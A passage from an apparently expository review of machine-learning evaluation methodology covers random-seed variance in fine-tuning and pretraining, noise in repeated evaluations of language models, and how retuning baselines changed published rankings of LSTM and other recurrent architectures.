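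Comparing seeds across tasks gives better evidence. All four tasks use a last layer of the same shape, so one seed gives the same starting weights on each. Weight seed 12 came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. If the weight seed made no difference, the chance of any seed finishing in the top three on all four tasks would be about 0.5%. So the starting weights seem to matter, but not much. Fixing the weight seed and varying only the data order removed between 9% and 21% of the variance on the three small tasks, and fixing the data order instead removed even less. Most of the variance comes from the combination of the two seeds, and a good combination can't be carried over to another dataset.

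Dodge and colleagues also found that researchers can search for lucky runs with less computing time by starting many, checking them early and finishing only the promising ones. With enough computing time for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan was to start 41, train them 30% of the way and finish 11. Stopping runs early makes N harder to state, because the winner is the best of 41 attempts but a paper could describe the search as 11 completed runs.

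### Can a better recipe remove the noise?

If the spread comes from failed runs, a better training procedure might remove it. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) investigated why runs fail. They counted a run as failed if its final accuracy was no higher than that of always giving the most common answer.

Earlier papers had blamed failed runs on small datasets, so Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 training examples and fine-tuned BERT with 25 seeds on each. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. The failures depended on the number of training steps. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have allowed, only one run failed across the three datasets.

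The failed runs never learned the new task. Their training loss stayed near −ln(1/2), the loss of a model that gives two answers equal probability. This is evidence against another proposed explanation, catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

The failed runs turned out to have vanishing gradients. The gradient tells the training algorithm how to change each weight, and in these runs it was close to zero in the lower layers, so only the top of the network learned anything. One cause was a detail of the original BERT recipe, which left out a part of the Adam training algorithm called bias correction. The correction multiplies the size of step t by

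√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

At the tenth step this factor is 0.15, and it rises towards 1 over the next few thousand steps. Without it, the first steps are several times larger and can push the pretrained weights into a region from which training does not recover.

Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 epochs instead of three. They compared their recipe with the original one and with Mixout, a remedy that Lee and colleagues had proposed. The table gives validation scores over 25 seeds.

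| Task | Recipe | Standard deviation | Mean | Best of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Original | 4.5 | 50.9 | 67.5 |
| RTE | Mixout | 7.9 | 65.3 | 74.4 |
| RTE | Longer, with correction | 2.7 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | Original | 3.9 | 84.0 | 91.2 |
| MRPC | Mixout | 3.8 | 87.8 | 91.8 |
| MRPC | Longer, with correction | 0.8 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | Original | 25.6 | 45.6 | 64.6 |
| CoLA | Mixout | 20.9 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
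| CoLA | Longer, with correction | 1.8 | 62.1 | 65.3 |

The new recipe raised the mean by 16 points on RTE and CoLA, but raised the best score by less than four points on RTE and less than one on the other two tasks. Groups that reported only their best run would hardly have noticed the problem. On RTE, choosing the method with the best of 25 scores would even have led them to the wrong remedy, Mixout, which has the highest single score but a lower mean and nearly three times the spread.

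Results still varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points on RTE, or seven to eight of the 278 validation examples. Runs whose training losses were almost identical and close to zero differed noticeably in validation accuracy. A better training recipe can prevent failed runs, but it does not make successful runs equally good on new data.

### Repeating the pretraining

Every fine-tuning run described so far began from the same released copy of BERT, which also depended on a random seed. Sellam and colleagues trained their 25 copies to measure how much the pretraining seed matters. Each copy took about 4.5 days to train on 16 of Google's TPU chips. They fine-tuned every copy five times on eight GLUE tasks and also tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

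On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new copies. It beat all 25 on a task about duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on SQuAD. If the original were another copy from the same procedure, it would be highest or lowest on any given task 2 times in 26, so chance would produce about one extreme result in ten or so tests. The SQuAD result is harder to attribute to chance. A possible cause is that Sellam and colleagues could not reproduce Google's training data and settings exactly. Thousands of papers about BERT tested only the original copy, which was unusual on at least two tasks.

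van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that predict the next word. They took five sizes of an existing family called Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and trained nine new copies of each with different starting weights and data order. With the originals, that made ten runs per size.

Accuracy at a given model size was mostly consistent from seed to seed. In two runs at the largest size, however, the training loss suddenly spiked and benchmark accuracy fell. The weight statistics of these runs had become abnormal long before their accuracy dropped. This early sign was of little practical use, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final result reliably.

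Models trained with different seeds reached similar accuracy but did not always give the same answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5.

Ten runs, two of which went wrong, are too few to show how often this happens at 410 million weights, let alone at the sizes in commercial use. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten copies of a seven-billion-weight model, differing only in their starting weights, but this is rare. Most groups that repeat pretraining do so with their smallest model.

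Five seeds can be enough to tell two methods apart. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text by pretraining a 400-million-parameter model on each cleaned dataset with five seeds. The mean scores on its main benchmark suite were 0.1539 and 0.1416, with standard deviations below 0.004, and every run on the better text beat every run on the other. The main results table reports single runs, which show a gap 14% wider than the gap between the means, but the conclusion is the same.

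Whether seed noise matters also depends on the benchmark. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) concerns models that train briefly on an artificial language before any real text. Across three seeds, this extra training improved the average score on ordinary tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Its effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A group using one seed could have reported either that the extra training helps grammar or that it hurts.

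### Large models in 2026

Groups that adapt today's open models usually fine-tune them, and in 2026 two of these groups found that the seed could decide their results.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, researchers fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and scored it on 1,000 questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. They spent several weeks building new training sets to raise the score. Then they retrained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been interpreting, so they withdrew five conclusions.

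The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. The usual error bar for a benchmark of this size is ±3.4 points, which covers only the luck of which questions are on the test. The researchers judged the training noise to be roughly twice as large as that sampling noise, but with three runs the ratio is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two of the runs had almost identical scores, so the estimate depends on the one bad run. In that run the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so the drop was partly a failure to follow instructions. The study shows that changing only the seed can make a fine-tuning run of this kind score about eight points lower, but not how often this happens.

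Other measurements hardly changed. All three models reasoned in Greek when asked in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. One accuracy effect also persisted, a gain of 6.9 points estimated from 15 separately trained models.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) audited methods that train a language model on its own answers. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, three rounds of training on mathematics problems. In one method, STaR, the model trains only on its solutions that reach the known right answer. In another, it answers each problem eight times and trains on the solutions that agree with the majority, so it needs no answer key.

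With the first seed, majority voting raised accuracy by 4.0 points. With two more seeds, it lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 1.0 points. The average change over the three seeds is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. STaR raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points on every seed.

Xu and colleagues also counted how many problems each model lost for every problem it gained. With the first seed, majority voting lost about half as many problems as it gained, which made it look less destructive than STaR. With the other two seeds, it lost more than it gained, which reversed the comparison.

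The same pattern appeared on a second test, 60 problems from the AIME, a competition for American high-school students. Across three seeds, majority voting changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. Language models give varying answers even without retraining, but here that variation was small. Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem, and repeated measurements of the untrained model all fell between 17.5% and 18.0%. Nearly all of the spread therefore came from training. Training on solutions from a stronger model gave gains of 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points, so three seeds were enough to detect an effect of that size.

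A group that trained once with the first seed could have published a four-point gain for a method that, judging from three runs, has no effect on average.

### Estimating noise from checkpoints

Few groups can afford to pretrain a large model ten times. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, proposed a substitute that needs only one run. During pretraining, the benchmark score wobbles from each checkpoint to the next. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the scores of the last n checkpoints, divided by their mean:

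noise = √[ Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1) ] / m̄

Here mᵢ is the score of checkpoint i and m̄ is the mean. Suppose the last five checkpoints score 60.2, 61.0, 59.8, 60.6 and 60.4. Their mean is 60.4 and their standard deviation is 0.45, so the noise is 0.45 / 60.4, or 0.7%.

To check whether variation between checkpoints can stand in for seed noise, they trained 20 one-billion-weight models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between checkpoints. The R², which is 1 when one measure predicts the other perfectly, was 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

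They then compared the noise with the signal, which they define as the gap between the best and worst of 25 models, again divided by the mean. Each model was trained on a different collection of text. For one-billion-weight models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the signal was only 1.2 times the noise. If 25 scores were drawn from one normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest would be about 3.9 standard deviations. Picking the best text collection by its GSM8K score at that size would therefore be close to picking at random.

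Averaging a model's scores over its last few checkpoints makes comparisons between models more reliable. Heineman and colleagues measured how often two small models trained on different sets of text ranked in the same order as two large models trained on those same two sets of text. When models were ranked by their average score on 30 benchmarks, the orders agreed 68.9% of the time using only the last checkpoint and 71.3% using the mean of the final checkpoints.

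An R² of 0.86 means that the method ranks benchmarks well by how noisy they are, but not that scores vary as much between checkpoints as between seeds. All the checkpoints of one run also share the same starting weights and early training. If a run settles at a low score, as the Greek model did with its second seed, its last checkpoints could agree closely and make the noise look small. Another run would be needed to detect the problem.

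### What changing the seed leaves out

A seed study measures only the variation that the seed controls, which is sometimes less than the researchers intended. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, the seed changed the starting weights and dropout, but all three runs saw the training data in the same order. The researchers noticed this, reported their standard deviations as a lower bound, and gave the one-line fix.

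Even a complete reshuffle uses the same training examples. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) includes models pretrained on documents drawn at random from a larger pool, and the draw has its own seed. At the 3.33-billion scale, three different draws gave a standard deviation of 0.45 on the main test suite, while three training seeds on one draw gave 0.09. Rerunning only the training would have underestimated the noise fivefold. At the 1.34-billion scale, the training seeds varied more than the draws, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.26. Each figure comes from three runs, so neither ratio is precise, but the two sources of noise clearly need to be measured separately.

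The same goes for the division of data into training, validation and test sets. All 127 reruns of the two name taggers used one standard split, so they show only which tagger does better when trained and tested on those articles. A different split might favour the other tagger, and running more seeds on the standard split would not reveal this.

Rerunning a method with different seeds also shows its performance at only one hyperparameter setting, and the spread between seeds depends on that setting. On CoLA, Mosbach and colleagues cut the standard deviation from 25.6 points to 1.8 by changing the training recipe. A group that measures seed noise at one learning rate and assumes the same noise for a method tuned differently may be wrong by a factor of ten.

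Rerunning a model with different seeds doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test questions, because every rerun answers the same ones. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret video, ran one already trained model with three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points. It warns against using that figure to judge whether two models differ, because it considers the choice of questions the main source of uncertainty. The Greek study found that training noise was larger than the noise from the choice of questions, but the two results don't conflict, because *VANTAGE-Bench* did not retrain its model.

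Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which captures variation from both training seeds and the choice of test examples in a single error bar. It draws a new set of seeds and a new set of test examples from those available, allowing repeats in each, and computes the average score. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the averages gives the error bar. When each new model starts from the same pretrained copy as its baseline, the method resamples the two as a pair, so any luck they share cancels out when their scores are compared.

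Checking a model's lead against both sampling error and seed variance can change what a results table supports. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) trained models to find Latin sentences that reuse older texts. The best model led by 0.13 at retrieving the source of a reused sentence, well beyond both the sampling error and the spread over three training seeds. At detecting which sentences were reused, the gap between it and a rival was clearly larger than the seed noise on one of three metrics and about the same size as the noise on the other two.

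## Repeating the evaluation of the same language model

The retraining studies measured how scores vary when the weights change, but two evaluations of the same finished language model on the same questions also usually give different scores. A group can therefore evaluate a model several times and publish the highest score. This takes far less compute than training several models, and readers can't tell from a results table that it happened. In this section, one evaluation means one attempt at every question on the test.

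### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually picks each one by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. A different token early in a mathematics solution can lead to a different method and a different answer. The seed for these draws is separate from the training seed, and most software uses a new one for each evaluation.

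At temperature 0 the score still varies between runs, even though the software always takes the likeliest token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. They ran each model inside two programs that let it edit files and run commands, and evaluated every combination ten times. The highest and lowest of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. At temperature 0 the standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points, and none of the six combinations had a lower standard deviation than at the model's usual temperature.

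The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the hardware, on how the software divides the work between chips, and on how many other requests it is handling. This usually makes no difference to the output, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found variation under greedy decoding, and noted that commercial services seldom guarantee a fixed seed.

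Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. One model in the SWE-bench experiment solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

Researchers also introduce differences through choices they make once per evaluation, such as the wording of the prompt, the limit on answer length, and the script that finds the final answer in the model's text. A script that compares characters will mark "1/2" wrong if the answer key has "0.5", while one that checks mathematical equality will accept it. Repeating an evaluation with the same prompt and script does not average out these effects, because they shift the score of every repeat in the same direction.

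### A test with 30 questions

Suppose a model answers each of 30 questions correctly with probability 0.5. The variance of one answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the standard deviation of the score is

√(0.25 / 30) = 0.091, or 9.1 points

If the model instead always solves 15 of the questions and never solves the other 15, its average score is also 50%, but the standard deviation is zero. In general, if the model solves question i with probability pᵢ, the variance of the score on n questions is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), divided by n².

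The expected best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A group that evaluates the first model 16 times and reports its best score can therefore expect to publish about 66%, which is nearly five more correct answers than the model's average, even though the model hasn't improved. With the second model, the group would publish 50% no matter how many times it ran the evaluation.

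Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 recent programming problems. For 79.7% of the problems, on average, a model's five attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so only about a fifth of the problems contributed visibly to the variation between evaluations.

### Sixteen seeds and four models

In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary on small mathematics tests. They evaluated 20 open reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. They concentrated on four models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model. The benchmarks were AIME24 and AIME25, which each contain the 30 problems from one year of the AIME competition, and GPQA Diamond, which contains 198 multiple-choice science questions.

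As a reference, they evaluated each model 64 times, with a new seed for every inference, and averaged the scores. When they repeated this with identical settings, the averages differed by 0.0 to 1.4 points. They then drew 16 fixed seeds at random and scored each model under each one. The table shows the results on AIME24, in percent.

| Model size (billion weights) | Average of 64 evaluations | Lowest and highest single evaluation | Lowest and highest score under 16 fixed seeds |
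|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31.2 | 20.0 – 43.3 | 18.3 – 36.7 |
| 7 | 54.4 | 36.7 – 70.0 | 41.7 – 65.0 |
| 14 | 69.2 | 56.7 – 80.0 | 58.1 – 76.2 |
| 32 | 71.8 | 60.0 – 83.3 | 66.7 – 75.0 |

The choice of seed seems to change scores no more than ordinary sampling does, though Zhu and colleagues conclude that it matters far more than ordinary fluctuation. Their reference for ordinary fluctuation is a difference between two averages of 64 evaluations, whereas their score for each fixed seed is close to a single evaluation. They repeated every question 16 times per seed and averaged the results, but the same seed mostly gives the same answers, and for the two smaller models the score never changed after the second repeat. Single evaluations of the smallest model have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so 16 draws should cover a range of about 21 points, and the fixed seeds covered 18.

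A seed that gives one model a high score does not necessarily do so for another. Seed 7716 gave the 7-billion model its best score, 65.0, and the 14-billion model its second-worst, 62.7. Anyone who evaluated each model once with that seed would have ranked the smaller one higher, although its average is 15 points lower. One other seed of the 16 also reversed the order.

In the same data, the smallest model's score has a standard deviation of 5.9 points. It would be 8.5 if all 30 questions were equally hard for the model. When its 64 evaluations are divided into four consecutive groups of 16, the best scores in the groups are 43.3, 43.3, 36.7 and 36.7. These average 40.0, so reporting the best of 16 evaluations overstates the model's average score by almost nine points.

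Zhu and colleagues also changed the evaluation settings one at a time, again averaging 64 evaluations. Some AIME problems include a diagram, and omitting it or encoding it differently changed scores by up to 3.9 points. Placing the instruction before the question rather than after changed the four main models' scores by no more than 2 points. On GPQA Diamond, reordering the options or moving the correct answer changed most models' scores by more than 5 points, and one model's by 16. Some evaluation software always puts the correct answer in position A, and most models scored higher that way than with random placement. With the answer at A, the four DeepSeek models scored 2.2 to 6.5 points above DeepSeek's own published figures, though other differences in setup may have contributed. A group that tries several prompts and keeps the best score can make such shifts look like an improvement.

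### Gains that shrink under controlled evaluation

In early 2025, many groups trained small open models further by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, and reported large gains. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated these models with the same software in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The published AIME24 scores they examined used between one and 64 attempts per question, at temperatures from 0 to 0.7. AIME24 has 30 questions, so with one attempt per question, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

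The table gives the mean and standard deviation of scores for models built from DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, over ten seeds on the AIME tests and three on MATH500.

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
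| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10–15% on several tests. The best of the three, Open-RS2, leads the starting model by 2.6 points on AIME24, which is less than the standard error of that difference (2.9 points, with ten evaluations of each model). DeepScaleR leads by 8.3 points, more than three standard errors, and also leads on AIME25 and MATH500.

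Hochlehnert and colleagues plot the recent gains against the range of the starting model's scores, and suggest that a gain inside that range is not significant. This test is too strict for averages, because a mean of ten evaluations varies about a third as much as a single evaluation. DeepScaleR's gain can therefore be real even though the starting model might occasionally score 37 by luck. They also conclude that FastCuRL's improvement did not carry over significantly to the newer AIME25 problems. Its gain there is 4.7 points with a standard error of 2.0, so it is smaller than on AIME24 but probably not zero. All these comparisons concern single released models. Nobody retrained DeepScaleR with other seeds, so its score is evidence about the released model, and more training runs are needed to test whether its recipe works better.

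They also evaluated the same models on five computing clusters and found AIME24 differences of up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 for a 7-billion-parameter one, even after averaging over seeds. Part of that difference is sampling noise that the averaging did not remove. If the standard deviation is 6 points per evaluation, the highest and lowest of five ten-seed averages would typically differ by about 4.4 points even if the hardware had no effect. Changing the evaluation software left one model's score the same and changed another's by 4.5 points, but with three seeds per setup, that gap is four answers out of 90.

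### One attempt, any of five, or a vote

Papers report at least three kinds of accuracy when a model answers each question several times. Average single-attempt accuracy is the share of all attempts that are correct, and it estimates how often a user who asks once gets a correct answer. Any-of-k accuracy counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of questions for which the most common answer among the k attempts is correct.

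People often write the first of these as pass@1 and the second as pass@k. The names can mislead, since a pass@1 score can be an average over 64 attempts. The best of k evaluations differs from both because it takes the highest total score, not the best attempt at each question. The table compares all four with k = 5. The first two rows are the 30-question tests described earlier. In the third, the model solves half of the questions 60% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The vote counts a question as solved if at least three of the five attempts give the correct answer.

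| Test | Single attempt | Best of 5 evaluations | Any of 5 attempts | Majority vote of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question solved half the time | 50 | 61 | 97 | 50 |
| Half always solved, half never | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half solved 60%, half 30% of the time | 45 | 55 | 91 | 42 |

Voting helps on questions that the model usually gets right and hurts on those that it usually gets wrong. If the model makes five attempts and an answer needs three votes to win, voting raises a 60% chance of a correct answer to 68% and lowers a 30% chance to 16%. If the wrong answers are scattered, a correct answer can win with fewer than three votes, so the effect of voting may be better than this. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that averaging over attempts leaves a model's expected score unchanged while voting changes it. A majority-vote score for a new method therefore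 can't be fairly compared with a single-attempt score for its baseline. The baseline would also have used only a fifth of the compute.

Any-of-k accuracy is useful when answers can be checked automatically, for example by a software project's tests. Otherwise, a problem can count as solved even though a user has no way to tell which attempt is correct. In the SWE-bench experiment, one model solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt, 52.9% on at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If every problem had been equally hard, the any-of-five score would have been 88%.

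Different measures can also favour different methods. On AIME24, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR beat its starting model by 9.0 points on a single attempt, but by only 0.6 when a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was correct, and by 0.2 with ten attempts. Its training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. s1.1, a larger model fine-tuned on worked solutions, improved by 5.7 points on a single attempt and 13.5 with ten, so its training had increased the number of problems it could solve.

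Reporting only a model's best score over several evaluations hides how much its scores vary. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on office tasks in real business software, found two models with the same best score of 0.80 over three evaluations, but one model's scores varied so much that its best result was not reproducible.

### Which questions, and which training run

Repeating an evaluation tells researchers how the score would vary on the same questions. Most readers want to know how well the model does on questions of that kind, and the test contains only a sample of them. Zhou and colleagues write the variance of a score on N questions, with R attempts at each, as

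variance = (B + W / R) / N

where B is the variance in difficulty between questions and W is the average variance between attempts at the same question. When every question has a 50% chance, W is 0.25 and B is zero. When half are always solved and half never, W is zero and B is 0.25. With one attempt per question, both tests have a standard error of 9.1 points as estimates of performance on new questions, although the second gives the same score every time. Extra attempts help only with the first.

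On their 99 programming problems, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. They also checked the common practice of treating 99 problems with five attempts each as 495 independent results. The resulting interval was about half the correct width for performance on new problems and twice the correct width for performance on those 99.

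Wang found the opposite balance when comparing models, with sampled answers usually adding more noise than the choice of questions. The two results are consistent because Wang measured differences between two models on the same questions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, which cancels much of B but not the randomness in their answers. The balance also depends on temperature. On a test of reasoning about code, the choice of questions contributed most of the noise at temperature 0.2 and sampled answers contributed most of it at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

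The Greek study found that training noise was larger than the error from the choice of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* retrained no models, so it could not measure training noise. It also used greedy decoding, which left the choice of test items as almost the only source of noise. This error was smaller for tasks with more items, with a 95% interval of about ±7.5 points for a task with 163 items and ±1 point for one with 3,276. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which retrained speech models, also reports that test-sampling error is strictly smaller than training variance, but it estimated training variance from only six runs.

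Other studies report that training noise and test-set noise are about equal, but they compare a standard deviation with a confidence interval. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the standard deviation between training seeds was 0.62 to 0.97 points on a text-similarity score, and the 95% interval from resampling the test set was 1.7 to 2.0 points wide. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the standard error was 0.43 to 0.51 points, and training noise was larger by up to a factor of two. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* similarly compares the standard deviation over seeds for its Latin model with half the width of an interval, which is about two standard errors. Both studies used three seeds, so the ratios are rough.

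A model claim needs the error from the choice of questions and, if the answers are sampled, from the sampling. A method claim needs training noise as well. *Graph-model gains, edge dependence, and the value of correct claim structure* (2026), a study of models that predict patent lawsuits, gives a formula for the difference between methods A and B:

variance of the difference = S_A² / n_A + S_B² / n_B + T

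S is the standard deviation of a method's scores across its training runs, n is the number of runs, and T is the variance due to the choice of test cases. To estimate T, the researchers resampled the test cases 2,000 times and measured how the scores of different runs varied together. Training more models does not reduce T, because all runs are scored on the same test cases.

Suppose S is 1 point for both methods and T is 0.25. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.33 + 0.33 + 0.25), or 0.96 points. With thirty runs each, it is 0.56, and it cannot fall below 0.5 without more test questions.

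One run per method is not enough to calculate S. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), which compares models fine-tuned for Bashkir, used one seed for most of its experiments and acknowledges that its intervals account for variation from the test examples but not from training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) substitutes the S of configurations that it trained with several seeds. That is better than leaving the term out, but it assumes that the noise is the same in every configuration, and the BERT experiments showed that the noise can differ widely.

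## Retuning the baselines

To find out whether a newer method is better, researchers have to tune the baseline just as thoroughly. Running more seeds cannot make up for an under-tuned baseline. Several groups have retuned baselines this way since 2017, and some well-known rankings changed.

### Three recurrent networks and one tuner

Until the late 2010s most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a summary of it forward. The standard design was the LSTM, introduced in 1997. By 2016 two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and the NAS cell, seemed to have overtaken it on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. A computer program had picked the NAS cell as the best of thousands of candidate designs. At about 24 million weights, the published test perplexities were 78.4 for the LSTM, 65.4 for the highway network and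 64.0 for the NAS cell.

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested whether the newer designs would keep their lead under equal tuning. They gave every architecture the same total number of weights, either 10 million or 24 million, and the same automatic tuner, Google's Vizier. Vizier builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the validation score and uses it to choose the next settings to try. It searched over the learning rate, several dropout rates, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and the share of the weights used to represent the vocabulary. The tuner ran until the scores stopped improving, which took about 1,500 trials for a four-layer LSTM. They then took the checkpoint with the best validation perplexity and scored it on the test set.

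| Architecture | Earlier published score | Retuned, 24 million weights | Retuned, 10 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 63.5 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 62.7 |

After retuning, the LSTM, the oldest design, came first at both sizes. Retuning improved the LSTM by 20.1 points, the highway network by 3.2 and the NAS cell by 4.3. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained so little because its developers had already tuned it extensively, which they call nearly unavoidable during model development. The developers of the NAS cell had also run a grid search before publishing.

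Hyperparameters account for only part of the LSTM's 20.1-point improvement. The score of 78.4 dates from 2014, and that network lacked two later improvements: sharing the same word representations between input and output, and variational dropout, which switches off the same units at every word of a passage. When Melis and colleagues removed either feature from their best LSTM, its perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2 or 64.5. A better starting point is a two-layer LSTM with both features and 28 million weights, for which Inan and colleagues had reported 69.0. The retuned two-layer LSTM reached 59.6 with fewer weights. That 9.4-point improvement is larger than the 5.0 points by which Inan's LSTM had trailed the NAS cell.

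The LSTM's lead over the NAS cell is less certain than it looks in the table, because Melis and colleagues tried the LSTM at three depths and each competing architecture at only one. With one layer each and 24 million weights, the LSTM scored 59.5 and the NAS cell 59.7, which is a tie. With 10 million weights, the one-layer LSTM was 3.1 points ahead.

### Settings borrowed from another dataset

Melis and colleagues also used WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of the Penn Treebank. Earlier papers had usually reused their Penn Treebank settings on it. A one-layer LSTM with 24 million weights scored 76.3 with Penn Treebank settings and 65.9 when they tuned it on WikiText-2.

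Retuning improved the LSTM's score from 76.3 to 65.9 (lower is better). This 10.4-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst retuned architectures of the same size, which scored 65.9 (LSTM), 69.8 (NAS cell) and 75.6 (highway network). A paper that compared the retuned highway network with an LSTM on borrowed settings would have reported the highway network ahead, 75.6 to 76.3, although it was the weakest of the three when all were retuned.

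The NAS cell did worse here than on the Penn Treebank, the dataset the search program had used to choose it. Melis and colleagues suspect that the design had overfitted to that dataset, but they would want results for deeper versions before concluding that. If they are right, this is another case of the winner's curse, caused by selecting the best of many architectures rather than the best of many seeds.

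On Melis and colleagues' third dataset, 100 million characters of Wikipedia, retuning did not put the LSTM ahead. With 46 million weights, the LSTM and the highway network both scored 1.30 bits per character (lower is better), and the highway network's published 1.27 remained the best. Melis and colleagues had trained for 14 epochs, about a tenth as long as the highway network's developers. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2018) later reported 1.232 for a three-layer LSTM with 47 million weights after 50 epochs, so even the retuned LSTM had been undertrained. In parallel with Melis and colleagues' work, Merity's group had reached perplexities of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2 with a carefully regularised LSTM.

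### How much of the ranking was luck

A tuner that tries 1,500 settings may just find a lucky run. To check, Melis and colleagues retrained the best settings with new seeds. The scores varied by the equivalent of 0.4 points on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2. Rerunning with the same seed gave almost as much variation, because of rounding. The validation scores that the tuner had picked were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun, so there was a small winner's curse.

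From this they concluded that a perplexity gap of 1.0 between models trained this way is robust. That threshold may be too low. If 0.4 and 0.5 are standard deviations, two runs of the same model will differ by more than 1.0 about 8% of the time on the Penn Treebank and 16% of the time on WikiText-2. The LSTM's leads over the NAS cell are safer because they are larger, at 1.4 on the Penn Treebank and 3.9 on WikiText-2.

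They also considered whether a grid search could have matched the tuner. For a four-layer LSTM, most settings in the neighbourhood of the best one gave perplexities within 3.0 points of it. A grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters would place at least one point in that neighbourhood. The paper gives the size of this grid as 6^5, or nearly 8,000 trials, but it is 5^6, or 15,625. The correct number strengthens the case for using the tuner, which needed a tenth as many trials. The grid would also have been too coarse, because an error of 3.0 points is twice the LSTM's lead over the NAS cell. Two groups that each ran all 15,625 trials could still have disagreed about which architecture was better.

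### Rankings that change with the budget

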